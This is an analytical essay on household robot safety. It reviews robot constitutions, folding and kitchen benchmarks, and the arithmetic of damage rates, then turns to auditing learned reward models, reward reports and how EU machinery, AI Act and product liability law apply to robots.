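None of these rules distinguishes a phone number from litter, but a robot could be given a written rule that does, such as "Ask before throwing away anything with handwriting on it." In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put lists of written rules, called constitutions, into the prompt of the model that directs a robot. They generated the rules from images of hazardous scenes and from hospital injury reports, and had a model amend rules that led to poor answers. With the best constitution, answers matched human judgements on 84.3% of their ASIMOV benchmark, a higher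 rate than with constitutions written by people.

That leaves about one judgement in six wrong, which is too many for a model with sole control over a stove. The benchmark also mostly tests whether a model can judge if an instruction or action is undesirable. A model can correctly judge that cracking a mug is bad while the arm it directs is about to crack one. Written descriptions of failure barely improved GVL's scores in the study by Tian and colleagues, which suggests that language is more useful for deciding what a robot should attempt than for detecting what it has just done. A rule about handwriting belongs in the planning step, while protecting the mug requires limits on the force the arm can apply.

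Asking interrupts the owner, and an owner who is asked about every scrap of paper will soon always answer yes. If wrongly discarding a note is 100 times as bad as an interruption, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that someone wants the note exceeds 1%. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues suggested a less disruptive option, in which a cleaning robot throws out sweet wrappers but puts stray phones aside because they probably belong to someone. If the robot puts doubtful papers in a tray, the owner can still recover them and can answer ten questions at once in the evening.

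### Who in the household decides

Researchers chose the numerical limits in these studies. Zhang and colleagues took theirs from another policy's behaviour, Balaji and colleagues set damage limits by hand, and Fan and colleagues drew thresholds from safety standards, hardware limits and similar references. Leaving the choice to researchers makes sense for contact forces, which families have no special knowledge of, but less sense for the receipt.

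Sermanet and colleagues accept that what is desirable varies between people and contexts, and they don't propose one constitution for everyone. They label their benchmark by letting people vote, which is reasonable for a test set but can go badly wrong in a kitchen. Two housemates may think a receipt is litter when the third has written a number on it. If the robot follows the majority, the counter is slightly tidier but the third housemate loses the number.

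The side effects literature gives some support for a different rule, that the person who bears the loss should have the strongest say. Amodei and colleagues describe avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests, and note that there is no need to avoid an effect everyone likes. For disposal, the rule means asking the item's owner, not whoever gave the instruction, and using the tray when the robot can't tell who that is. Preferences inferred from the state of the room would be a poor substitute here, because a counter reflects the combined habits of everyone who uses it, and possibly just those of the person who tidies most.

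Households shouldn't be able to approve every side effect. An owner may reasonably let a robot move vases, but not carry boiling water over a toddler. I would have the maker and the law set minimum protections that adult residents can add to but nobody in the home can switch off by voice. A child should be able to stop the robot, but it shouldn't throw away medicine just because a child says yes.

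Visitors haven't set any preferences, and the robot may have no record of them or their belongings. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot that mustn't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy. That rule is easy to write, but it protects a guest only if somebody has told the robot about the allergy. A sensible default is for the robot to ask about allergies before serving food to a stranger, and to leave unfamiliar bags and coats where they are.

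Physical contact is easier to test. *Tripwire* (2026) introduces 168 simulated kitchen scenes in which a person moves around and can get in the robot's way, and an attempt succeeds only if the robot finishes without touching the person. Such a rule covers visitors as well as owners because it doesn't depend on who the person is. To apply rules about permission, however, the robot has to distinguish an adult resident from a child or a guest, which may mean collecting images of people who never agreed to it. Blurring people on camera protects their privacy but could make that distinction harder, so a maker that offers both blurring and permission rules has to show that they work together.

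## What folding and kitchen benchmarks show about readiness for homes

Researchers have measured many times how often robots finish household chores, especially folding T-shirts, but they have seldom measured how often robots damage something. An owner would want to know both before leaving a robot alone with the laundry and the kitchen counter.

### Folding at a fixed station

Chen and colleagues tested SARM by having a robot fold shirts at a single station with two arms on a table and a fixed overhead camera. The robot had three minutes to fold a flat shirt neatly and put it in the corner, or five minutes if the shirt started crumpled. They used a red, a black and a blue shirt, with four attempts per shirt for each task. The policy trained with SARM's scores succeeded in 10 of 12 attempts from flat and 8 of 12 from crumpled, compared with 1 and 0 for plain imitation.

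Twelve attempts leave a lot of room for luck. A standard way to express this, the Wilson interval, includes every true success rate $p$ that lies close enough to the observed rate $\hat{p}$:

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For 8 of 12, $\hat{p}$ is 0.667. The gap between $\hat{p}$ and the true rate about equals the right-hand side if the true rate is 0.39 (both are about 0.28) or 0.86 (both are about 0.19), so the result is compatible with any true rate from roughly 39% to 86%. The robot might fail on most crumpled shirts, or on only one in seven. For 10 of 12, the range is 55% to 95%.

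LeRobot's 90% success rate comes from 20 attempts and combines two tasks. The robot folded 10 of 10 shirts that were already laid out, in 41 seconds on average. It also spread, folded and put aside 8 of 10 crumpled ones, in 96 seconds. The team made two consecutive attempts at each shirt and judged every attempt from video. Clothes from a laundry basket are crumpled, so 80% is the more relevant figure for a home, though with only 10 attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. LeRobot publishes confidence intervals and notes that even large differences between policies can be luck with 20 attempts each.

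LeRobot used SARM's scores to rank demonstrations and to weight the actions within them, but the choice of demonstrations seems to have mattered more. Every policy trained on all 5,688 recordings failed on every crumpled shirt, with or without reward weighting. The team then assembled 1,200 recordings with a more consistent technique, and further training on these gave 1 success in 10 on crumpled shirts. Adding reward weighting and expressing movements relative to the robot's current position raised this to 5 in 10. The same recipe with a stronger starting policy gave 8 in 10. The learned reward probably helped, but it's unclear by how much because the team changed several things at once.

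Two other projects used a learned score as the reward for practice on a real robot. In their work on SARM2, Chen and colleagues introduced SPIRAL, a method in which a small network learns to correct the policy's movements from SARM2's scores of the robot's practice attempts. They compared three rewards over three rounds of practice at folding shorts in three colours. The robot had two minutes to fold shorts that started flat and four minutes for shorts that started crumpled.

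| Training | Folded from flat | Folded from crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Demonstrations with SARM2's scores, before practice | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Practice with a success signal recorded by a person | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Practice with Robometer's scores, after fine-tuning | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Practice with SARM2's scores | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

The team argues that the success signal made crumpled folding worse because a single signal at the end doesn't identify which part of a three-minute flattening stage went wrong. That may be so, but a drop from 4 successes in 12 attempts to 2 in 12 could easily be chance. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of 76%. A person also had to reset the scene between attempts.

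The cloth-folding robot that Yang and colleagues trained with RARM succeeded in 2 of 30 tests before practising. It succeeded in 4 after 30 practice attempts, 12 after 60 and 25 after 90. This is good evidence that a robot can learn to fold from a learned reward, and the range for the final success rate is a fairly narrow 66% to 93%. But the robot practised and was tested on one shirt that started flat, so the result is little evidence that it could fold a basket of mixed clothes.

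### Competitions and more varied clothes

The LeHome Challenge, a 2026 competition in garment folding, covered many more clothes. Its simulated round used 80 garments, with ten attempts at each, and the organisers supplied training data for half of the garments. An attempt succeeded if certain points on the garment, such as the two sleeves, ended up close enough together or far enough apart. The best of the 62 entries, a policy described in *Learning to Fold*, succeeded 79.63% of the time, ranging from 70.0% for short-sleeved tops to 93.5% for shorts. Every garment started flat, which is the easier version of the task. Some of the failed folds looked almost correct and narrowly missed a threshold.

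Eight teams went on to the final, where a jury scored their performance on real robots. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports a top score of 895 out of 960 points. *Learning to Fold*, whose team came second with 865, gives the maximum as 1,080, so the top score could be 93% or 83% of the maximum. The order changed a good deal between the rounds. The team with 895 points had come sixth in simulation, and the team that came second in simulation finished sixth in the final with 470 points.

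The final is also weak evidence about learned rewards. The second-placed policy was trained in simulation on its own predictions of success and progress, but its fine-tuning on a real robot used no reward or value function, partly because several training signals needed information available only in simulation. The fine-tuning instead gave extra weight to moments when a person had taken over to correct the robot.

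Zhuang, Fan and colleagues (*FoldBack*, 2026) tested their robot on 33 real garments from six categories, which represent a wardrobe much better than three shirts would. Its success rate was 75.2%, compared with 45.7% for the strongest earlier method. The robot checks whether each grasp worked and, if it didn't, moves back and tries again somewhere else. This approach seems promising for homes because the robot recovers during the chore and needs no extra training on recoveries.

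A finished garment may still not be good enough. In another 2026 competition, the winning robot picked up, loaded, aligned and smoothed 25 T-shirts, but *TCAM for Autonomous Deformable Manipulation* (2026) reports that only 22 were smooth enough. Combining two skills is also still hard. Home laundry requires both flattening and folding. The policies in *ClothDojo* (2026), a garment benchmark published in November, can do either one with simulated clothes, but the policy that combines them doesn't yet do both reliably in sequence.

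### Simulated kitchens and houses

Success rates on kitchen tasks are much lower. *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator with 365 everyday tasks and 2,500 kitchens, which combine 50 floor plans from real American homes with 50 styles. The researchers trained four policies by imitation, without a learned reward, on 100 human demonstrations for each of 300 tasks. The best policy, GR00T N1.5, completed an average of 20.0% of attempts across 50 test tasks. It completed 43.0% of attempts at single skills, such as opening a drawer. On tasks that combine several skills, it completed 9.6% of attempts if the task was in the training data and 4.4% if not.

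These tests took place in the kitchens used for training, so the 4.4% is for new chores in familiar kitchens. In a customer's home, both the chores and the kitchen would be new. But these are baselines from March 2026, and results on a similar benchmark have since risen quickly.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is an annual competition in which robots do chores in simulated houses, often moving between rooms and handling several objects. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-placed entry of 2026 and reports the official results. The winner completed 48.2% of attempts, the second-placed entry 41.2% and the sixth-placed entry 28.9%. The 2025 winner completed 12.4%, with a looser time limit of 2 times the average human time instead of 1.5. The 2026 competition also had 100 tasks instead of 50, but on the 50 tasks from 2025, the policy by He and colleagues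 completed 38.1% in the team's own tests, so easier new tasks don't explain the improvement.

He and colleagues trained their policy by imitation, without a learned reward. They also trained a network to estimate how far a chore had advanced, but they used its output to indicate the current stage to the policy, not to score the policy's behaviour. The official list gives only a short name for the winner's method, so it doesn't show whether that method used a learned reward.

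The competition ranks entries by a Q-score, which gives credit for partly completed chores. Partial credit is useful to researchers but can mislead an owner. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which describes another entry, reports a Q-score of 0.700 for both cooking a frozen pie and tidying a bathroom. The robot finished the pie in 7 of 10 attempts but the bathroom in only 2. It never finished cleaning a patio or cooking Brussels sprouts.

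Selecting the best attempts can mislead even more. He and colleagues completed 40.9% of attempts with a fixed system. When they took the best result for each starting situation across all their earlier tests, the figure was 79.5%, which they correctly present as an optimistic upper bound. A company could create a similar impression by filming many attempts and publishing only the good ones.

Simulators also leave out many problems with real cloth, liquids and grippers. RoboChallenge's Table30 avoids this by running policies on real robots, and it supplied the videos for RRM-Bench-1K. But its tasks take place at an organiser's table, which is still quite different from doing a chore in an occupied kitchen.

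### Successes with something broken

Balaji and colleagues, whose simulator tracks damage to objects, point out that BEHAVIOR-1K and RoboCasa define success only by whether the robot reached the goal. According to *ENPIRE* (2026), a program in RoboCasa checks the goal condition when the attempt ends. If a robot knocks a glass off the counter while putting a plate in the sink, the check can still return "true".

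*SafeCasa* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looked for tasks completed unsafely in recordings of the GR00T N1.5 policy moving objects around RoboCasa kitchens. In some attempts, the robot dropped an object that happened to land in the right place. In others, it hit something but still completed the task. People labelled 249 of the policy's attempts as safe or unsafe. Two small vision-language models detected none of the unsafe attempts but were still right 66.7% of the time, which implies that about a third of the attempts were unsafe. The recordings may not be a representative sample, so this shouldn't be read as the policy's accident rate.

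After training on unsafe examples, the best VLM was right 74.7% of the time. The test made detection easier than it would be in a home, because the images of unsafe attempts were centred on the moment the accident began. Simulator records are an imperfect alternative, since Kim and colleagues found that safety checks based on them often disagreed with people who had watched the video.

Clutter makes collisions much more common. In *RoboPRO*, the rate of collisions with objects was 0.03 in clean scenes and 0.27 to 0.37 in cluttered ones, while collisions with furniture hardly changed. In one example, the robot knocked over a bottle while carrying something else. A benchmark with a tidy counter would greatly underestimate how often a robot hits things in most kitchens.

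A few developers do count contact in real folding. In *ALOE* (2026), a hand-written reward treats a collision with the table as a failure, along with empty grasps, gripping several layers of cloth and folding before the garment is flat. This is an improvement, but it doesn't cover collisions with other objects, such as a wine glass on the table.

The table compares the main results. None of the success criteria covers contact with a person.

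| Test | Learned reward in training | What counts as success | Breakage, spills or contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts, SARM | Yes, to weight demonstrations | Neat fold in the corner within the time limit | Not counted |
| T-shirts, LeRobot | Yes, to rank and weight demonstrations | Pass or fail, judged from video | Not counted |
| Shorts, SPIRAL | Yes, as the reward for practice | Fold within the time limit | Not counted |
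| Cloth, RARM | Yes, as the reward for practice | Complete three-stage fold | Not counted |
| LeHome winner, simulation | Yes, to guide training | Distances between points on the garment | Not counted |
| LeHome runner-up, real robot | Only in the earlier simulated training | Jury's points for the fold | Not counted |
| RoboCasa365 baselines | No | Program checks the goal at the end | Not counted |
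| BEHAVIOR 2026, second place | No | Program checks the goal conditions | Not counted |
| Sunday's test in unseen homes | Not disclosed | Star rating of the fold | Not counted |

### Tests in real homes

In Sunday's evaluation, Memo successfully folded 778 of 785 garments in homes it had not seen before, the strongest published result for any household chore. Treating the attempts as independent gives a failure rate between about 0.4% and 1.8%. The true uncertainty is larger because attempts in the same home share a table, lighting and one family's clothes. If Memo does badly in one home in fifty, a test in a few homes could easily miss the problem, even with many garments per home.

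This result shows that robots can fold away from the station where they trained. It doesn't show that learned rewards are safe to train on, since Sunday hasn't disclosed whether it used one.

Physical Intelligence's two-hour laundry session in a new home shows that a policy trained with a learned value function can work outside the laboratory, but one session can't establish a failure rate. No published kitchen test, including HomeBody's, is nearly as large as Sunday's folding evaluation.

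### What changes between a benchmark and a home

Unfamiliar clothes may be the smallest problem for folding robots in homes. *Learning to Fold* reports only slightly worse performance on unseen garments than on trained ones, and Sunday found no gap between familiar and new environments after broad pretraining. Unusual items still cause trouble. One pair of real long trousers looked so much like shorts that the LeHome policy stopped folding too early in one of two attempts. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) helps separate such effects by dividing its 50 attempts at folding trousers into four groups, based on whether the garment and its position are familiar. Each group has 12 or 13 attempts, so the benchmark can detect only large differences.

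Cameras are a less obvious difference. The LeHome policy shrinks each picture from 640 × 480 pixels to 224 × 224. Shrinking the pictures in two steps instead of one made a change people could hardly see, but the success rate in simulation dropped significantly. The policy had learned details of the pictures that have nothing to do with clothes. It also failed on a real robot until it had further training with varied camera positions and lighting. After that, it handled small day-to-day changes fairly well.

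A change of camera can affect the reward model too. SARM scores shirt folding from a camera fixed above the table, a view that a mobile robot usually doesn't have. A developer who wants to keep training the robot in homes therefore has to test both the policy and the scores the reward model produces from the robot's own cameras.

In a laboratory, somebody puts the next shirt in place after each attempt. At home, each chore starts wherever the last one ended. He and colleagues cite an experiment on BEHAVIOR tasks in which completing one skill didn't always leave the robot in a position to begin the next. Even without that problem, errors add up. If a robot folds each crumpled shirt correctly 80% of the time, independently, the chance that ten shirts in a row come out right is

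$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

A badly folded shirt left on the table could make the next fold harder and reduce that chance further.

Laboratory tests also take place under supervision. An engineer who sees the arm moving towards a glass can stop it, so the accident never appears in the results. If the team then excludes the interrupted attempt, the published rate describes how the robot performs with someone ready to intervene. Sunday's figure of 99.8% of task time without remote operation is useful, but a few seconds of help at the right moment can prevent a serious accident while barely changing the percentage.

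Most tests are short as well. BEHAVIOR's time limits average just under nine minutes, and LeRobot's longest uncut folding video lasts 15 minutes. Physical Intelligence's espresso robot ran longer, for 13 hours, and Sunday's autumn trial lasted several weeks. Over months, grippers wear, camera lenses get greasy and the family buys new furniture. The maker may also update the policy, and the old results would then apply only to the previous version.

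### Two sums about reliability

Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of chores and does five a day. The expected number of failures per day is

$$5 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.5$$

A robot that does five tasks a day and succeeds at 90% of them would fail about once every two days, or roughly 180 times a year. If failures are independent, the chance of a week without one is $0.9^{35}$, or about 2.5%. The owner would have to check the robot's work every day.

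By the same calculation, a robot with Sunday's folding success rate of 99.1% would fail about once every 22 days, and one with the BEHAVIOR winner's 48.2% success rate would fail more than twice a day.

The second sum concerns damage. Suppose the probability of damage in each run is $p$, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no damage in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, this chance must be at most 5% when $p$ is 0.001:

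$$0.999^n \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

A maker therefore needs about 3,000 runs without damage. If one run does cause damage, the number rises to about 4,700. At five chores a day, 3,000 runs would take one home 600 days, but 100 homes could complete them in six days.

None of the folding tests at fixed stations is close to this size, and their published results don't count damage to the home. If SARM's 24 folding attempts had caused no damage, that would only rule out damage rates above about 12%. Sunday's autumn trial covered 1,860 garments, so the same result there would rule out rates above about 1 in 620.

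The calculation also assumes that somebody notices all the damage. If inspections find only half of it, 3,000 apparently clean runs show a damage rate below 1 in 500. The runs must also resemble later use. Folding 3,000 shirts without damage is no evidence that a robot can handle wine glasses safely, and a clean record in one kitchen provides little evidence about how it will perform in another.

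Even a true rate of one damaging incident per 1,000 chores may not be good enough, since at five chores a day it means nearly two incidents a year. Many families would accept that rate for broken mugs but not for boiling water spilled near a child, where the limit would have to be far lower and the number of runs needed to verify it far higher. No company could prove that its robot met such a limit by waiting for accidents, so it would also need physical safeguards and tests of dangerous situations.

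### The case for starting in homes anyway

It would be too strict to keep laundry-folding robots out of homes for years because of these sums. If a robot folds 20 shirts and gets two wrong, the owner can refold them in a minute or two and has still saved most of the work. A 90% success rate is poor for an unattended appliance but quite useful when failures are harmless, visible and easy to fix.

Remote help makes a less reliable robot more useful. Suppose 100 robots each do five chores a day and ask for help with 10% of them. If each call takes five minutes, the operators spend

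$$100 \times 5 \times 0.1 \times 5 = 250 \text{ minutes}$$

which is little more than four hours of work a day. Such a service could begin long before robots work reliably alone. It helps only if the robot asks, however. The monitors described earlier missed most setbacks, so an operator may never hear about the pills in the bin.

The best argument for early deployment is probably that laboratories don't know which failures matter. *Learning to Fold* describes preparing for the LeHome final mainly by correcting the robot in the hardest situations. Most of the real starting positions were easier than expected, and the paper says that practising clean folds would probably have earned more points. If a specialist can misjudge a competition with published rules, a company will surely misjudge thousands of kitchens.

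Reward models need experience in homes too, because their training data contains few real accidents. Homes will produce failures that nobody thought to stage, such as those caused by a cat asleep in the laundry basket.

Failures in homes provide useful data only if somebody records them. An owner who later finds a cracked mug needs a way to report it, and the maker has to find the moment in the video and label what went wrong. If the maker saves only the attempts that its reward model scored low, it will collect more examples of the mistakes the model already detects and miss the others.

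Collecting this data also puts the family's belongings at risk, and a crumpled shirt is easier to justify than a broken glass or lost medicine. A maker could start with folding on a clear table, have people inspect a random sample of apparently successful runs, and count damage separately from success. If the maker later added the kitchen counter, it would need a new count, because a good record of folding shirts provides almost no evidence about how well the robot would handle pills.

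## Who audits the reward, and what an audit must check

If a household robot throws away its owner's pills, the owner has at best a video of the accident. Only the maker can work out what score the reward model would give that video, and whether such scores shaped the robot's policy. A reward audit examines what a reward model gives credit for and how the developer uses it. The auditor needs access to the scores and must be able to report findings against the developer without losing their job or contract.

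### What each possible auditor can see

| Possible auditor | Can usually see | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier of the reward model | Its weights, training videos and labels | The policies that customers train with it |
| Robot maker | The policy, its practice attempts, their scores and customers' complaints | Independence |
| Academic testers | Open reward models, and policies that developers submit | Most commercial rewards and video from homes |
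| Certification bodies | A sample robot and the maker's documents | Training records that no standard asks for |
| Regulators | Injury reports, and documents they can legally demand | A reason to ask about the reward before an accident |
| Insurers and courts | Claims, and records that a contract or court order covers | A view of the training while it is under way |
| Owner | What the robot does at home | Any record of the training |

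Suppliers look for faults, but they find them more easily in other people's models. Robometer's developers showed that RoboReward gave high scores to robots that had handled the wrong object, and that these errors reinforced the wrong behaviour in online training. Luo and colleagues later found the same kind of error in Robometer, which they could examine because it is open. Outsiders can't examine a reward model that a company keeps on its own servers.

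A robot doesn't need its reward model once training is finished, so nothing in the finished robot shows what reward it was trained on. A tester can buy the robot, count good folds and broken mugs, and publish the results without learning whether the maker used a learned reward at all. If none of the test kitchens had medicine on the counter, the robot could get a perfect result even if its reward model gave the highest score for throwing medicine away.

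### What the audit examines

Identifying what produced a score requires more than the reward model's name. Liang and colleagues count the prompt, question style, frame selection and output format as parts of the evaluator. In their benchmark, switching from pairs of frames to whole sequences changed a model's combined accuracy on rises and falls by up to 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1. One model, Jev 1.14, gave the same answer under both styles for only about two thirds of the steps. Changing which camera came first also changed the verdict more often than rerunning the same input did.

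An auditor has to record the version of the weights, the exact prompt, the frames, the camera positions and the rule that turns a score into a reward. On one set of drawer attempts, Luo and colleagues found that 89% of wrong-object failures passed the success threshold in Robometer's published recipe, compared with 73% of real successes, so practice would have stopped more reliably after an attempt on the wrong drawer than after a success on the right one.

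An audit also needs a few hundred labelled rollouts from the policy that the maker is about to train. Two people should label each rollout without seeing its score, and should record side effects separately from success. If they can't agree whether a counter is clear, the definition of "clear" is too vague to judge any score against.

The auditor should also choose the starting conditions or draw a random sample from the complete log. Tian and colleagues point out that developers often filter failures out of robot datasets or withhold them, so a maker's archive may give too favorable a picture.

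Some serious mistakes will be too rare to appear in the sample, so the auditor has to stage them. Staged failures should look as much like success as possible, such as the robot wiping with an empty gripper or putting the right box in the wrong place. Liang and colleagues found that under two of the open models, TOPReward and VLAC-8B, at least half of such failures reached a final score typical of completed work. The auditor can also stage matched pairs of videos. In one, the robot bins an empty carton, and in the other it makes the same movement with a full box of pills. If the two scores are nearly equal, the reward does not distinguish rubbish from medicine. A third version should hide the box from the camera, since the evaluators tested earlier could not report missing evidence.

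An auditor must get data on outcomes from a source other than the reward model, such as a simulator's own records. In a test kitchen, someone can photograph and count the objects before and after each attempt, and check the bin. If a simulator is available, the auditor can also ask for a control like the one Luo and colleagues used, a second copy of the policy trained on the true outcome.

All of this applies to one version. Detecting a change by testing robots alone takes a lot of attempts. For an 80% chance of detecting that an update raised a failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of attempts with each version is roughly

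$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

If failures double from 1% to 2%, $n$ is about 2,300. Rescoring a library of labelled videos with an updated reward model needs no robot. The auditor should keep part of the library secret so that the maker can't tune the model to it. The auditor should also add failures by each new policy, because a policy's mistakes can change while the reward stays the same.

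### Reward reports

An auditor also needs a written account of what the maker intended. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposed a format for one. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022), a white paper, brought the idea to policymakers, with social media, transport and energy as its application areas. The format has six sections, and the last column below gives hypothetical entries for a robot that clears counters.

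| Section | What the developer has to answer | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who deploys the system, and how long is this reward in use? | Maker, dates, address for complaints |
| Optimization intent | What is in the reward, what do people only monitor, and what reward hacking is known? | Cleared surface is in the reward; discarded medicine is only monitored |
| Institutional interface | Whom does the system affect, and how can they contest what it does? | Residents, guests and remote operators; how to report a lost letter |
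| Implementation | How does the developer build and measure the reward? | Reward model, prompt, cameras, source of the labels |
| Evaluation | What did the tests cover, and do they apply to real use? | Rollouts in 20 kitchens, and how these differ from customers' |
| System maintenance | When will the developer revisit the report, and what has changed? | After each policy update, or any report of lost medicine |

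For a household robot, the format's most useful question is about oversight metrics. The developer lists quantities that matter but are not in the reward, and explains why they are missing and why someone must monitor them. To answer properly, the developer has to consider things like wine glasses before the robot encounters them.

The changelog distinguishes a reward report from a model card, the usual fact sheet about a trained model. Each entry records what changed and why, so a reader can see whether the maker added a reward term for medicine before or after the first complaint. Gilbert and colleagues also ask for triggers that reopen the report between scheduled reviews. One example they give is a group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit. For household robots, this could be a group of owners.

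They also ask developers to watch for exogenous feedback, meaning changes in the surroundings that the system itself causes. For example, a family that has lost a letter to the robot will stop leaving letters on the counter. The manufacturer then records fewer lost letters even though the robot has not improved, and the next family to buy one faces the same risk.

The published examples of reward reports include Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, a game-playing system, film recommendations and traffic control, but no household robot. The larger weakness is that the developer writes the report. A developer can truthfully write that a reward penalizes broken glass even if nobody has checked that the reward model detects it. An auditor can use the report as a list of claims to test.

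### RoboArena: testing a policy without receiving it

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets outsiders compare robot policies without seeing their inner workings. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm. Each policy ran on a remote server that received camera images and sent back movements, so a company could take part without handing over its policy's weights.

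A central server picks two policies at random and gives the evaluator only their internet addresses. The evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs both policies from closely matched starting positions. Each attempt gets a progress score from 0 to 100. The evaluator then chooses the better attempt and explains the choice. Because the evaluator doesn't know who made each policy, loyalty to a laboratory can't easily influence the choice.

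The simplest way to turn such choices into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy an ability $\theta$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

If $A$'s ability is higher by 1, evaluators should prefer it about 73% of the time. The model treats all comparisons as if they were made under the same conditions. But when neither policy can do a task, the choice is nearly random, and a policy may be good at handling drawers and bad at handling cloth. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for task difficulty and each policy's strengths, which the program estimates from the preferences alone.

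They collected 612 comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, they also had evaluators run the other five policies on every task, for a total of 612 × 7 = 4,284 attempts. The ranking from the blind pairs agreed with this exhaustive test better than the ranking from a conventional evaluation with a fixed list of 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking.

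For household robots, RoboArena's main attraction is that evaluators choose the tasks. A maker can't prepare for a kitchen that an evaluator arranges that morning, with a pill box next to the milk. But a ranking only compares policies, so the best of seven may still break glasses. Atreya and colleagues did not test RoboArena against dishonest evaluators, and they warn that developers may optimize for the ranking. *RoboColosseum* (2026), which describes a similar, later arena, notes that RoboArena covers only one type of robot and makes it hard to vary one factor at a time.

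RoboArena also tests policies, not the rewards used to train them. A maker could test the rewards in part by submitting two policies that differ only in their training reward.

### RRM-Hub: testing the reward model itself

RRM-Hub, the open-source toolbox that Liang and colleagues released with their benchmark, tests a reward model's scores directly. A developer writes an adapter, a short program that declares the questions the model can answer, the inputs it takes and the form of its output. The toolbox then runs every applicable test, stores the raw outputs and reports each capability separately. Adapters for 14 existing methods are already available and also work on new videos.

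A second auditor can use the raw outputs to repeat the analysis, and could detect a rescaling chosen to make the results look better. An adapter could presumably also call a company's server, which would keep the weights private, as in RoboArena.

The published videos can serve as a test only for a limited time, since anyone can train on them. Recordings also can't show what behaviors a policy will find once it starts optimizing for the score. RRM-Hub suits the first stage of an audit, before tests on the maker's own policy.

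### European machinery and AI law

The EU's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Whether it covers household robots is unclear, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the EU's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules. A wheeled laundry robot with Wi-Fi looks rather like such an appliance, but a general-purpose humanoid is harder to classify.

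Where the regulation does apply, a third party must assess systems that ensure safety functions and have "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", according to the European Parliament's summary, *Regulation on machinery products*. A safety function is meant to reduce a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. Stopping the arm before it hits a child is a safety function, but folding is not. A reward model that only scored practice attempts therefore appears not to need this assessment. The same network may need assessment if the maker also installs it as a monitor that stops the arm, but only in that role.

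The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025), a standards blog, takes the term to include models that stopped learning before the sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. A narrower reading would cover only machines that keep learning. Neither reading clearly covers a network that was never part of the machine.

Regulators can demand the source code of safety-related software if they need it to check compliance. But the European Union defines source code here as the "currently installed version", and the training reward is not installed on the robot. If sensor data controls an autonomous machine's safety-related operations, the technical file must also describe, "where appropriate", the data and the development, testing and validation processes. It is unsettled whether this includes the reward. A regulator could argue that it does, but a maker could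 answer that a general description is enough.

The rules on updates are also incomplete for this purpose. Manufacturers must keep a log of safety software versions for five years. But only a change that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan can count as a "substantial modification", so a planned new policy would not trigger a fresh assessment under that rule.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has broader duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028.

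For machinery, the Omnibus also moved the duties to the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write them into that law by 2 August 2028, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the change, says the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems must carry over, along with its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. If a robot counts as an appliance with a radio instead, these machinery rules don't cover it. The AI Act might then apply directly, because it lists radio equipment separately.

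The AI Act comes close to requiring developers to disclose the reward. The technical documentation of a high-risk system has to state what the system is designed to optimize for and how the developer used other companies' pre-trained tools. A maker that trained a policy with a bought reward model would have to disclose both the optimization target and its use of that model. It is unclear whether the version for machinery will keep that wording and which household robots will count as high-risk. The Commission's guidelines on classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

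The AI Act probably does not cover the reward model while it remains in the laboratory. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A trial in customers' homes would not be exempt.

Makers have a reason to check their rewards before these questions are settled. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until harmonized standards for the Machinery Regulation exist, makers must follow current technical standards in their risk assessments and, to avoid liability, must also consider the state of science and technology. That science now includes published evidence that a learned reward can make wrong-object failures more common.

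### Liability after an accident

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for damage from a defect without proof of negligence, whether the defect came from a reward, a demonstration or a mechanical fault. The owner of a robot that destroyed property has to show the defect, the damage and the link between them.

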